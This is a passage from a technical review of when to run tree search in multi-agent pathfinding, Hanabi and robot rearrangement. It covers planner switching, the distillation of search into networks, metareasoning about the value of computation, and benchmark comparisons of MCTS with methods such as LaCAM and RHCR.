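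To decide when to switch planners, the program compares the two planners' paths in each round. It records a 1 if the learned planner leaves fewer pairs of colliding agents and a 0 otherwise. If the average of the last 20 results is 0.3 or less, the program switches to the fast planner for the rest of the run. The comparison adds little work because the learned planner already uses the fast planner's paths as a guide.

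Measurements on a crowded random map show why the program should switch planners. In the first round, the learned planner left 14.6% fewer colliding pairs than the fast one but took almost 13 times as long. By the hundredth round, it left 2.3% more colliding pairs and took about seven times as long. It still produced far fewer individual collisions, but the program accepts new paths based on the number of colliding pairs, and several collisions between the same two agents count as one pair.

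The results depended on the map. On a 25×25 map of rooms with 281 agents, LNS2+RL solved 98% of 50 problems within ten minutes, while LNS2 solved 36%. On an empty map of the same size with 484 agents, LNS2+RL solved 6% and LNS2 solved 18%. These figures measure the effect of adding the learned planner. To show what the switch contributes, Wang and colleagues would also need to report a version that uses the learned planner to the end. They varied the switching threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 on a small map, and success ranged from 50% to 59% without a clear trend, so the exact moment of the switch may not be critical.

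Because the program can't switch back, it would miss a difficult group of agents that appeared late in the run. The trigger also depends only on how often the learned planner wins, not on how long each win takes.

### Leaving an agreed policy in Hanabi

Selective search is harder when an agent's moves also carry information. In the card game Hanabi, two to five players cooperate to build five stacks of cards in the right order, for up to 25 points. Players can see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a limited number of hints. They therefore rely on conventions, which let a player use a particular hint or discard to tell a partner something beyond its literal content.

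Lerer, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games*, start from an agreed policy that all the players know. After seeing a partner's action $a$, a player updates the probability of each possible hidden state $s$:

$$P(s\mid a) = \frac{P(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{s'} P(s')\,\pi(a\mid s')}$$

Here $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the partner's policy chooses $a$ in state $s$. Suppose your card is equally likely to be playable or worthless, and by convention your partner gives a certain hint exactly when it is playable. After the hint, you are sure you can play the card. But if your partner has begun to search, and the search also chooses this hint half the time when the card is worthless, the probability that the card is playable is 1/(1 + ½), or two thirds. You can work that out only if you know what the search would have chosen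 in each case.

The simplest solution is to let only one player search. The others always follow the agreed policy, so the searching player interprets their actions correctly. On each turn, it samples possible hidden cards, tries every legal move and simulates the rest of the game with everyone following the agreed policy. These rollouts include any mistake a partner would make after misreading the move, so the search can avoid misleading moves. The player departs from the agreed move only if another one scores at least 0.05 points better on average. This threshold guards against moves that look better by chance. It also cuts the number of rollouts per turn to about a tenth when combined with a rule that stops testing moves once they are clearly worse than the best one.

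Two players who search independently misread each other's moves, and Lerer and colleagues found that they play badly. Several players can search only if all of them can reproduce each search exactly, down to the random numbers. The partners can't see what the searching player sees, so they have to repeat the search for every hand that player might be looking at. In a two-player game, there can be nearly ten million such hands.

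The players therefore agree on a limit for the number of possibilities. In the basic version, a player searches if the number is within the limit and otherwise follows the agreed policy. Everyone can calculate this number from public information, so everyone knows whether a move came from a search. In an improved version, a player may search immediately, and the partners reconstruct the search later, once further hints have ruled out enough possibilities. Until they have reconstructed it, only the player who searched may search again.

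Robots that search separately need something similar. Suppose robot A starts to search because it sees seven others. Robot B may not know this, since some of the seven are outside its view, and may expect A to keep heading for its goal when A is about to step aside. A trigger based on repeated positions is easier to share, since two robots that block each other can each remember where the other has been.

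The Hanabi tests also show that the benefit of extra searching can shrink quickly. The table gives results for two players who start from SmartBot, a hand-written policy. The limit is the largest number of possibilities for which the players will reproduce a search.

| Who searches | Limit | Turns with search | Rollouts per game | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 0% | – | 22.99 |
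| One player | – | 50% | 150,000 | 24.21 |
| Both | 80 | 56.2% | 3 million | 24.30 |
| Both | 2,000 | 77.2% | 52 million | 24.46 |
| Both | 10,000 | 86.0% | 180 million | 24.48 |

Searching on half the turns gained 1.22 points. Searching on another 36% of turns added 0.27 points but took 1,200 times as many rollouts. With a stronger, learned policy, search by both players raised the score from 24.08 to 24.61, a record at the time. Lerer and colleagues also proved that search can't lower the expected score below the agreed policy's, apart from an error that shrinks with the square root of the number of rollouts.

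These results come from a Monte Carlo search that compares only the next move, much as Bertsekas's method does, and builds no tree, so they don't test MCTS. Looking further ahead soon becomes impractical. According to *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021), even a search over two moves, one for each player, would have to compare about 20²⁰ joint policies. The method in that paper instead retrains the policy network briefly before each move and keeps the result only if it beats the agreed policy by a set margin. It scored higher than the method of Lerer and colleagues, both with one player searching and with two. *Learned Belief Search* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) reduces the computation by using a neural network to estimate the hidden cards, so the program doesn't have to track every possibility. According to *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?*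 (2022), the best known agents for every number of players used search, with average scores from 24.62 for two players to 24.96 for four.

Human partners can't reproduce a program's search. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) points out that search can move far from the policy it started from, which is a problem when people have to interpret the moves. A program can limit this by accepting a lower predicted score to stay close to how people play. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) applied this to Hanabi, starting from a policy that imitated human players. The resulting agent scored much higher than that policy when playing with copies of itself, and predicted human moves at least as accurately.

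## Using tree search only during training

Even with a good trigger, robots that search need computing time and a simulator while they are moving. A developer can avoid both needs by running the searches beforehand, training a neural network to reproduce their results, and having the robots follow the network alone. In the corridor, for example, a search can find that A should enter the side cell when A is in cell 3 and B is in cell 4. If the network learns to give this move a high probability, A can later choose that move without simulating anything.

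### Search results as training targets

AlphaZero also searches when it plays, but its training method works for networks that will act alone. For a position $s$, its network returns the move probabilities $p$ and the expected result $v$. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it learns:

1. The program plays against itself. Before every move, it runs a search guided by the current network.
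2. It turns the visit counts at the root into probabilities, $\pi$. A move that received 160 of 200 visits gets 0.8.
3. When the game ends, it labels each position with the result $z$, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. It adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss below, then plays more games with the new network.

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

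The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. The second, the cross-entropy, is smallest when the network's probabilities equal those from the search. The third penalises large parameters, which makes the network less likely to memorise its training positions, and $c$ sets the strength of this penalty.

Suppose the network gives A a probability of 0.75 for moving right, 0.15 for moving down, and 0.05 each for moving left and waiting. In a search with 200 simulations, A moves down in 160, right in 20, and left in 10, and waits in 10. The second term is then 1.85. It would be 0.71 if the network's probabilities matched the proportions from the search, so training shifts probability from right to down. In the first term, the team's return can replace the result of the game. If the network predicted a return of 0.3 and the agents earned 0.77, the first term is 0.22.

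The method works because a search usually selects better moves than the network that guided it. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, a paper on AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo Zero, therefore calls MCTS a "powerful policy improvement operator". A better network leads to better searches, which provide better training targets. But if no simulation resolves a conflict, all the moves have about the same value, and PUCT distributes its visits roughly in proportion to the network's own probabilities. The targets then repeat what the network already does, so the network learns nothing about that conflict.

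The searches also take a lot of computation. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, with 1,600 simulations per move. For AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues used 5,000 processors to generate games and only 64 to train the networks.

A program can use search to provide training targets, to choose moves during training, or to choose moves afterwards. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) separates these uses in variants of MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game. One variant uses search only for the targets, another only to choose moves during training, and a third for both. The moves chosen during training determine which situations the network learns from. If agents always head for their goals, for example, the training data will contain few cases of an agent stepping aside.

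### Separate policies for goals and conflicts

In the 2021 paper that introduced the cost of conflict as a measure of hardness, Skrynnik and colleagues used search to train pathfinding agents. Each agent sees only an 11×11 area and, if its goal is farther away, the goal's direction. The method combines two policies. One learns to reach goals by trial and error without search, starting with nearby goals and moving on to more distant ones. The other learns from MCTS how to resolve conflicts.

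The search tree contains the actions of only one agent. The others take whichever action the current network rates highest, so a node has at most five branches however many agents there are. Each node records the time step as well as the agents' positions, which prevents cycles in the tree. The loss is the same as AlphaZero's but without the penalty on large parameters. The value target is

$$v^* = \frac{c_{\text{best}}}{c_{\text{taken}} + c_{\text{left}}}$$

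where $c_{\text{best}}$ is the length of the agent's shortest path when it ignores the others, $c_{\text{taken}}$ is the number of steps it took, and $c_{\text{left}}$ is its remaining distance at the end of the episode. In the corridor solution, A steps aside and scores 4/6 ≈ 0.67, while B scores 4/5 = 0.8. If A stood in cell 3 facing B until a limit of 20 steps, it would score 4/22 ≈ 0.18. A therefore benefits from stepping aside, but only because this gets A itself to its goal. An agent earns nothing for making way when it could have reached its goal just as quickly without doing so.

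After training, each agent adds the two policies' probabilities for each action and picks an action at random in proportion to the sums, with no rule for switching between policies. Suppose the goal-reaching policy gives agent A a probability of 0.90 for moving right and 0.02 for moving down, and the conflict-resolving policy gives 0.10 and 0.80. A then moves right with probability 0.50 and down with probability 0.41. If B keeps blocking it, A has a 79% chance of trying to move down into the side cell within three steps. The drawback is that the conflict-resolving policy also affects the agent's moves when there is no conflict.

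Skrynnik and colleagues also built a hybrid whose conflict-resolving policy came from QMIX, a method that trains agents together without search. They tested both hybrids and the separate policies on eight sets of 100 problems. Four sets were random, and four were "cooperative", meaning their problems were selected for a high cost of conflict.

| Problems | Agents | Best individual success | Best cooperative success |
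|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, 8×8 | 2 | Hybrid | Hybrid |
| Cooperative, 8×8 | 4 | Hybrid | Hybrid |
| Cooperative, 16×16 | 8 | Hybrid | No method above 2% |
| Cooperative, 32×32 | 16 | Hybrid | No method above 2% |
| Random, 8×8 | 2 | Goal-reaching policy | Goal-reaching policy |
| Random, 8×8 | 4 | Hybrid | Hybrid |
| Random, 16×16 | 8 | Hybrid | Hybrid |
| Random, 32×32 | 16 | Hybrid | No method above 2% |

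The goal-reaching policy did best only on the random maps with two agents, where the agents did not need to cooperate. Both hybrids, including the one trained without any search, beat the separate policies on the cooperative sets, so much of the improvement probably came from combining two policies. Further tests on the random 32×32 maps provide some evidence that search helps, since the hybrid trained with MCTS did best in most cases when the researchers varied the obstacles, the time limit and the number of agents.

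The near-total failures on the larger maps are harder to interpret. Training never involved more than two agents, so the networks had no examples of three or more agents blocking one another. But adding agents to the random 32×32 maps hardly changed the individual success rate, which suggests many agents failed because they couldn't find their way through a map they could only partly see. Even if each of sixteen agents had an independent 78% chance of arriving, cooperative success, which requires all of them to arrive, would be only 2%.

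### Imitating a central planner

A network can learn from any planner that chooses better moves than the network does. MAPF-GPT imitates LaCAM*, a non-MCTS planner that keeps improving its first solution. The training data consist of about a billion pairs, each containing one agent's observation and the action LaCAM* chose for that agent. Training minimises $-\log \pi(a\mid o)$, where $o$ is the observation and $a$ is the action. This is the second term of AlphaZero's loss with all the target probability on a single action.

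Imitation has a weakness known as distributional shift. The planner sees the whole map and coordinates all the agents, so its plans may contain few examples of the jams that a network with a limited view gets into. Once the network makes a mistake, it may face situations that were not in its training data. Andreychuk, Yakovlev and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Learnable Multi-Agent Pathfinding Solvers with Active Fine-Tuning*, therefore collected more data from the situations that the network handled badly. Their program works as follows:

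1. It runs the current network on a new problem with 32 agents.
2. It takes every 16th state from this run and gives LaCAM* two seconds to solve the rest of the problem from there.
3. It compares the costs of successive solutions. The cost should fall as agents approach their goals, so an increase suggests that the network has made the situation worse.
4. It finds the largest increase. If this is more than 3, it goes back to the state before the increase and gives LaCAM* ten seconds to find a better plan.
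5. It adds the first 32 steps of that plan to the training data.

One such plan provides at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs, so a round that collects 409,600 pairs needs at least 400 such plans. The network then trains for 1,000 iterations before the next round. Three quarters of each training batch comes from the original data, to preserve what the network had learned. The fine-tuning took 77 hours on four GPUs.

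Replacing LaCAM* with MCTS would make this procedure much slower. LaCAM* produces a complete plan for 32 agents within two seconds, while the tree search of Pitanov and colleagues took 4.2 seconds to choose a single step for 16 agents.

Andreychuk and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest version of MAPF-GPT, which has 2 million parameters. After fine-tuning, it solved significantly more problems than the 85-million-parameter version in mazes and in a warehouse, and about as many on random maps and city maps. The larger version had taken three times as many GPU-hours to train. SCRIMP still did best in the warehouse but was much worse in the mazes and on the random maps. The fine-tuning data came only from mazes and random maps, yet the network also improved in the warehouse, so some of what it learned carried over.

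In another test, the researchers compared three ways of continuing to train the small network. Their method reached the highest success rate in mazes. An older method called DAgger, which uses the planner to find the correct next action in states the network reaches, did worse than continuing to train on the original data. Andreychuk and colleagues suspect that agents need a whole sequence of correct moves to clear a jam, while DAgger records only the first. But they also gave the planner two seconds per state for DAgger and ten for their own method, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from choosing difficult cases. A better comparison would take 32-step plans from randomly chosen states.

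### Tree search for packing a shelf

*Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions* (Saha, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses MCTS to produce the training data. Its method, DISCO, controls a single robot arm, so there are no conflicts between agents. But the robot similarly needs to look ahead, because placing one object can use up the space that a later one needs.

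The policy first learns from examples of moving a single object. MCTS then searches for complete plans in a physics simulator, using the policy to propose moves and progressive widening to limit their number. From the finished trees, a second network learns to predict whether a move will lead to success. The target for a move is

$$y = \frac{\text{successful endpoints below the move}}{\text{all endpoints below the move}}$$

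If the search reached eight endpoints after a placement and six were successful, the target is 0.75. Training weights each target by $\log(1+n)$, where $n$ is the number of endpoints, so a target based on eight endpoints counts about three times as much as one based on a single endpoint.

AlphaZero's policy learns to match the search's visit counts, but DISCO's learns from every move in the tree that the arm could carry out, including moves that led to failure. The value network ranks the moves, so the policy only has to propose feasible ones. In one comparison, later searches succeeded 52.8% of the time with this training and 32.3% of the time when the policy learned only from successful plans, though both figures varied widely.

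At test time, the program samples several moves from the policy and carries out the one with the highest predicted value, without simulating their consequences. On 15 shelf-packing problems not used in training, the policy alone solved 13.3% before learning from the searches, 20.0% after one round and 46.7% after two. When the value network ranked the moves after the second round, success rose to 80.0%. Ranking a few moves by their learned value can therefore make up for some of the missing search, though this takes a few more network evaluations. On an object-stacking task, the policy and value network together solved 66.7% of problems.

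For shelf packing, the searches on 50 training problems took 47.7 hours. They eventually solved all 50, but this can't be compared directly with the 80.0%, because the searches made many attempts at each problem. To measure what the robot loses by not searching, the researchers would need to run the search on the 15 test problems too.

Acting without a simulator is especially useful on a real robot, which sees objects only through a camera and may not have an accurate model of them. The real arm packed a shelf in two of three trials and cleared tableware into a tray in one of three. The policy from before the searches failed all six trials. These trials are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that behaviour learned from simulated searches can work outside the simulator.

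### Faster decisions and unfamiliar conflicts

The fine-tuned MAPF-GPT takes about 0.16 milliseconds per agent and time step. At that speed, one computer would need about 0.03 seconds to choose moves for 192 agents, compared with almost a minute for MATS-LP's searches. The two measurements come from different experiments. The 0.16 milliseconds is the total running time divided by the number of decisions, so an agent running the network alone might take longer.

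Andreychuk and colleagues tested the network with up to 1,048,576 agents on an empty 2,048×2,048 grid. With half that number, every agent reached its goal within 128 steps. With the full number, 99.9% had arrived after 512 steps, leaving roughly a thousand still short of their goals. All the goals were within a distance of 64, so these agents had plenty of time, and the researchers report that they got stuck. The network cannot test new combinations of moves for such a group, but a search over the blocked agents' joint actions could if the group were small enough.

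A network may still gain a lot from search after learning from millions of games, as AlphaGo Zero's did. Silver and colleagues rated the network alone at 3,055 Elo and the same program with five seconds of search per move at 5,185. A 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, so the network alone would almost never beat the program with search. But it was nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, which searched on 176 GPUs and was rated 3,144. Training had therefore given the network much of the strength that earlier programs got only by searching. Go is a game between two opponents, so the gap may be larger or smaller in cooperative pathfinding.

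An unfamiliar situation doesn't always require a new search. Skrynnik and colleagues made some agents move at half speed, which had not happened in training. This did not affect individual success on the cooperative 32×32 maps and lowered it slightly on the random ones. A policy that reacts to each new observation can adjust to a slower neighbour because the situation still resembles those in training. But in the dead-end aisle with four robots queuing behind A, each robot has to back away from its goal before any of them benefits. Training with only two agents cannot produce such a queue, and more training with the same search would not help unless the search can find the way out.

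## When a search repays its cost

When a queue is unlike any in a network's training, a search over the blocked agents' moves may find a way to clear it. But the search takes time, so it is worth running only when its choice is likely to be enough better than the network's to outweigh the harm from the delay.

### The value of a computation

Metareasoning is the study of how a program should decide what to compute before it acts. *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates Russell and Wefald's 1991 definition of the value of a computation. This value is the expected improvement in the final decision minus the cost of computing, assuming the program makes the best use of any further computations. The program should keep computing as long as some computation has a positive value, and then act.

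Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, apply this to Monte Carlo simulations. If each simulation costs $c$ and the program runs $N$ of them before it chooses, it tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i \mu_i - cN\right]$$

where $\mu_i$ is its estimate of the value of action $i$ after those simulations.

Suppose a robot's usual move succeeds 70% of the time, and an alternative has an unknown success rate, with every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After $s$ successes in $n$ simulations, the estimate for the alternative is $(s+1)/(n+2)$. One success raises it from 1/2 to 2/3, which is still below 70%, so a program that plans only one simulation ahead would not simulate at all. But two successes in a row would raise the estimate to 3/4. That happens a third of the time and gains 0.05, for an expected gain of about 0.017. A program that plans two simulations ahead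 can stop if the first fails, so it runs 1.5 on average. Simulating is worthwhile if the penalty for each simulation is less than about 0.011 in success probability.

Hay and colleagues prove that if looking one simulation ahead favours running another simulation, so does the best strategy. However, a search that looks only one simulation ahead often stops too early. A trigger that runs a few simulations to see whether an agent's move would change has a similar weakness, because if only one combination of moves resolves a jam, the first few simulations will probably all fail.

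They also prove limits on how many simulations are worth running. On average, the best strategy runs at most the value of perfect information divided by $c$. In the example, knowing in advance whether the alternative would succeed raises the robot's expected success from 0.70 to 0.85, a gain of 0.15. If $c$ is 0.001, the average is therefore at most 150 simulations. In problems of this form, the best strategy also never runs more than a fixed number of simulations, here 207. Other problems have no fixed maximum, because successes and failures may keep cancelling out and leave the choice open.

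UCT has no such stopping rule. It comes from the problem of the gambler at the slot machines, for whom every play has real consequences and the playing never ends. A simulated move costs the same computing time whether it turns out well or badly, so UCT is too reluctant to test moves that look bad. Hay and colleagues instead estimate how much each further simulation could improve the choice at the root. For returns between 0 and 1, the value of one more simulation of an action $i$ that is not currently the best is at most about

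$$\frac{2\,(1-\bar X_{\text{best}})}{n_i}\,\exp\!\left(-1.37\,(\bar X_{\text{best}}-\bar X_i)^2\, n_i\right)$$

where $\bar X$ is an action's average return and $n_i$ is the number of times the program has simulated action $i$. A similar formula covers the best action. If two actions have 50 simulations each and average 0.7 and 0.3, the bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁷, so the program can stop. If they average 0.7 and 0.6, it is about 0.006, and another simulation may be worthwhile.

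The formula is less helpful when two actions are equally good. If both average 0.6, the bound is 0.016 after 50 simulations each, although it makes no difference which one the program picks. Robots crossing an open floor often have several equally short paths, so a program using this rule would keep searching where search is pointless.

Hay and colleagues tested their method in 9×9 Go. Their program stopped simulating when the estimated value of another simulation fell below 10⁻⁶, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. With 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of games against UCT. Some of the improvement may come from choosing simulations differently at the root, a change that *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (2020) describes as simple but often effective. Stopping early helped most with medium simulation budgets. It led to poor moves when budgets were small,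 and the saved simulations added little when budgets were large.

### A rule for starting a search

The same reasoning gives a simple rule for triggers. Let $p$ be the chance that the fast rule is about to run into a costly conflict, $r$ the chance that a search would resolve it, $g$ the time saved if it does, and $t$ the time the search takes. The search is worthwhile on average if

$$p\,r\,g > t, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{t}{r\,g}$$

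Suppose, for illustration, that a conflict delays a robot by ten steps of half a second each, a search resolves half of all conflicts, and the robot stands still for 0.2 seconds while it searches. Searching then saves time on average if the chance of a conflict is above 0.2/(0.5 × 5) = 8%.

In the earlier trigger example, there were 20 conflicts in 1,000 steps. Searching at every step would take 200 seconds and save only 50, because only 2% of the searches would meet a conflict. The trigger started 67 searches, of which 18 (27%) were useful, well above the threshold. Those searches would take about 13 seconds and save 45. Even with twice as many false alarms, they would save more time than they took, so a trigger doesn't have to be very precise when a conflict wastes much more time than a search takes.

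The result changes if other robots have to wait for the search. If 100 robots stand still for 0.2 seconds, they lose a total of 20 seconds. Freeing two blocked robots saves only 10 seconds, so the search isn't worthwhile even if it is certain to succeed. But the search may not delay any robots if it runs while they are carrying out their previous moves. If a robot takes half a second to cross a cell, there is enough time for a 0.2-second search, provided the program can predict where the robots will be when the search finishes. The remaining cost is the computing hardware and its electricity.

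### Average time and waiting time

Selective search can greatly reduce the average computing time without making a team much faster. Consider another invented example, in which an agent's policy takes 2 milliseconds, a search adds 200, and 5% of decisions trigger a search. The average decision takes

$$2 + 0.05 \times 200 = 12 \text{ ms}$$

compared with 202 milliseconds if the agent always searches. Now suppose 100 such agents trigger searches independently, each on its own computer, and none can move until all have decided. The chance that at least one of them searches is

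$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%$$

The team therefore waits about 201 milliseconds per step on average, compared with 202 if every agent always searched. Total computing time still falls from 20.2 seconds to 1.2 seconds per step, and so does the waiting time if a single computer makes all the decisions one after another.

If each agent independently triggers a search in 5% of its decisions, the chance that at least one of ten agents triggers a search in a given step is 40%. For 100 agents to get through half their steps without a search, each could trigger one in only 0.7% of its decisions. Real triggers are not independent, because agents that block one another tend to trigger together. If the 100 agents form 20 groups of five whose members always trigger at the same time, the chance of a search at the 5% rate falls from 99% to 64%.

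A team can also avoid waiting by pausing only the searching agents, but the agents that keep moving may change the situation before the search is finished. Because MCTS can be interrupted at any time, the team can also give every search a deadline and use the best action found by then. In the example, a deadline of 50 milliseconds would cut the waiting time by three quarters, but each search would run only a quarter of its simulations.

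### The assumptions behind selective search

The case for searching only at some moments or for some agents rests on five assumptions:

1. Costly conflicts are concentrated in a small share of decisions.
2. The program can detect them early enough.
3. Search resolves them better than a cheap rule would.
4. The simulator predicts accurately what will follow from each move.
5. Resolving one conflict does not create others nearby.

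How often agents conflict depends mostly on the map and the number of agents. In FICO's tests, most agents were free of conflicts on a sparsely filled map, but very few were on a crowded one. On a crowded map, a program that runs a search at every conflict is therefore searching nearly all the time.

Failures can also concentrate in certain places. In *MAPF-World*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict what an agent will see next and what its neighbours intend to do, and used these predictions to choose the agent's action. On open maps, 92% of agents reached their goals in time, but only 45% did on maps with narrow corridors. Success tended to be lower with more agents nearby, but did not fall steadily as their number grew. These results suggest that the trigger for search should take the shape of the map into account, which also fits the poor results of the trigger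 that only counts neighbours.

Early detection is harder. Yang and colleagues found that the network predicted actions correctly 66% of the time for agents that failed to reach their goals and 75% of the time for the others. A trigger based on these predictions would therefore be least reliable for the agents that most need help. Andreychuk and colleagues use a rise in solution cost to find mistakes during training. This is a more direct sign, but computing it takes too long for most moving robots.

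On a grid, detecting a conflict late usually delays the agents but does not make the problem unsolvable, because agents that can move into a jam can also retrace their steps. A loop detector can therefore work well even though it triggers only after the agents have wasted a few moves. Cars and aircraft may collide before they can reverse, so a detector for them must identify conflicts in advance.

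### PIBT and LaCAM

A search also has to do better than the available method that needs the least computation. For pathfinding with a central computer, that is often priority inheritance with backtracking (PIBT), in which an agent in the way inherits the priority of the agent behind it. As Jain and colleagues explain, every agent ranks the cells it could occupy next, including its present one, by distance to its goal. When an agent that has inherited priority has nowhere to go without swapping places, PIBT backtracks, and the agent that wanted its cell tries the next one on its own list.

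PIBT can clear the queue in the dead-end aisle, but it plans only one step ahead, which is a problem in the corridor with one side cell. Suppose A has priority and enters cell 3 while B waits in cell 4. A then claims cell 4 and pushes B back to cell 5. A needs to enter cell 5 next, but B has nowhere to go, so both agents stay put as long as A keeps its priority. If B has priority instead, it pushes A to the other end and gets stuck there in the same way.

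LaCAM can undo such moves, because it stores the configurations it has found and adds a constraint when PIBT leads it back to one of them. In the corridor, PIBT eventually produces the same two positions again, and LaCAM then tries other moves for A and B. Sooner or later it puts A in the side cell while B is next to cell 3, and PIBT then moves B past A.

The resulting plan may contain wasted steps, such as the ones where A pushed B back. Given enough time, LaCAM* would remove them and find an optimal plan. LaCAM can also establish that a problem has no solution, by running out of configurations to explore.

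LaCAM and MCTS both avoid listing every joint action, but LaCAM requires every agent's position and goal and assumes that the outcome of each move is certain. MCTS can average over random outcomes and other agents' uncertain behaviour. Standard pathfinding problems with a central planner have no such uncertainty, so averaging simulations has no obvious advantage over searching for one complete plan.

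Learning can still improve LaCAM on some maps. LaGAT, the version in which a network ranks the agents' next cells, found better plans than lacam3, a leading version of LaCAM, on small, crowded maps with many obstacles. On a larger, sparser map, lacam3's plans were already close to optimal, and LaGAT's first solutions were slightly worse. Jain and colleagues, who developed LaGAT, recommend it for maps of around 20×20 cells with many obstacles and agents. The extra computation helped only where agents were constantly in each other's way, as the first assumption implies.

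The network also has to be fast, because LaGAT runs it throughout the search. It needed at most 5 milliseconds to process 128 agents for one time step, compared with 50 for the smallest version of MAPF-GPT. Training took about 100 hours, followed by four to eight hours of fine-tuning for each map. That time is easier to justify for a warehouse whose layout never changes, where many plans can use the same fine-tuned network, than for robots exploring unfamiliar buildings.

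### Tree search on a shared benchmark

The POGEMA benchmark provides the broadest comparison that includes MCTS. Skrynnik and colleagues ran twelve methods on six sets of maps, and the table shows the throughput of five of the methods in lifelong pathfinding. The city maps measured 64×64 cells and held 64 to 256 agents. The puzzles were hand-made 5×5 maps on which two to four agents had to cooperate.

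| Method | City, 64 agents | City, 128 | City, 192 | City, 256 | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RHCR | 1.57 | 3.00 | 4.22 | 5.13 | 0.538 |
| MATS-LP | 1.57 | 2.98 | 4.04 | 4.69 | 0.394 |
| Follower | 1.50 | 2.82 | 3.95 | 4.81 | 0.319 |
| ASwitcher | 1.26 | 2.30 | 3.14 | 3.80 | 0.164 |
| LSwitcher | 1.23 | 2.23 | 3.06 | 3.67 | 0.206 |

RHCR is a central planner that repeatedly computes collision-free paths for the next few steps. MATS-LP runs a tree search for every agent. Follower combines path planning with a learned policy but does not run MCTS. The two Switchers alternate between a planner and a learned policy.

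Comparing MATS-LP with Follower suggests where tree search helps. On the puzzles, MATS-LP's throughput was 24% higher, well outside the margin of error. On the city maps, it was 2 to 6% higher with up to 192 agents and 2% lower with 256, and the margins of error overlapped in every case. In a separate test with a single agent on a large map, MATS-LP took 179.9 steps on average and Follower took 181.0, so there was almost nothing for a search to gain. The two methods' policies also contribute to these differences, but the results fit the assumption that search is most valuable in tight conflicts.

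On the puzzles, the Switchers had about half the throughput of MATS-LP or less. A likely reason is that neither of the policies they switch between can work out a coordinated sequence of moves, so even a good trigger for switching would be of little use. Skrynnik and colleagues attribute the Switchers' mediocre results partly to their having no map in advance, but that is less of a handicap on a 5×5 map, where an agent can quickly see most of the cells.

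RHCR did best throughout, although MATS-LP tied with it on the city maps with 64 agents. RHCR led by 9% on those maps with 256 agents, and by 37% on the puzzles. These results show that a warehouse with a reliable central computer has a stronger option than separate tree searches. They don't establish that RHCR's search is better than MCTS, because RHCR plans for the whole team with full information, while each agent in MATS-LP sees only its surroundings and can't tell what its neighbours have decided.

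MATS-LP was also the slowest method in the warehouse tests, though its running time grew more slowly with the number of agents than RHCR's. Skrynnik and colleagues had earlier measured up to 300 milliseconds per decision.

The benchmark doesn't directly compare MATS-LP and LaCAM, because it runs MATS-LP only on lifelong problems and LaCAM only on one-shot problems. In the one-shot tests, LaCAM solved every puzzle, while the best learned method, SCRIMP, solved 85%. Other measurements suggest that LaCAM is also far faster than tree search. LaCAM typically planned complete paths for 400 agents in less time than the tree search of Pitanov and colleagues took to choose one joint action for 16. These tests used different maps and computers, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

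Differences in team size also make it harder to compare results across papers. Wang and colleagues surveyed more than 200 papers and found that researchers test classical planners with 1,000 agents or more, but mostly test learned methods with 10 to 100. A method that works well with 50 agents may never have been tested in the crowding that makes a problem difficult. A fair test of selective MCTS would compare it with PIBT, LaCAM and a systematic joint search such as ODrM*, starting each method from the same jams with the same time and information.

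### Lookahead without a tree

A program can look ahead without building a tree by comparing a few complete sequences of actions. *MA-WAM* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with two neural networks that stay fixed after training. At each step, a policy generates eight candidate sequences of joint actions. A learned model of the world predicts what would follow from each over at most eight steps and adds up the predicted rewards. The agents carry out the first joint action of the best candidate, then repeat the process. Unlike MCTS, this method never combines the beginning of one candidate with the end of another or uses early results to decide what to try next.

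The method was tested in 30 settings, none of which was a pathfinding benchmark. They covered simulated robots whose joints act as separate agents, StarCraft battles, and moving particles that spread out or chase one another. The method improved the average result in 26 settings compared with carrying out a single sequence from the same policy, with a mean gain of 22.0%.

That mean is inflated because some of the policies scored close to zero without the lookahead. In one setting, the score rose from 1.4 to 4.5 on a scale where an expert scores 100, a gain of 223%. Without this setting, the mean gain is about 15%. Summing the scores within each group of tests before comparing them gives gains of 14.4% for the particles, 7.7% for the robots and 2.8% for StarCraft.

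Zou and colleagues report that their method adds 12.1 milliseconds, but this covers only scoring the eight candidates, not generating them. On the same graphics processor, generating and scoring eight candidates one after another took 473.7 milliseconds, while generating just one took 64.4. Generating all eight in a single batch reduced the generation time to between 78 and 111 milliseconds, depending on the task. The lookahead therefore adds about 400 milliseconds to each decision without batching and tens of milliseconds with it.

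Using the model to pick one of the eight candidates worked better than picking one at random in 23 settings, so generating more candidates is not enough by itself. Weaker policies also gained more. The gains averaged 2.6% for policies trained on the best data for each task, 14.9% for those trained on medium data and 50.8% for those trained on the worst. Gains were largest where the policy had room to improve and the model ranked outcomes reliably, which are the cases where $g$ and $r$ are high in the rule for starting a search.

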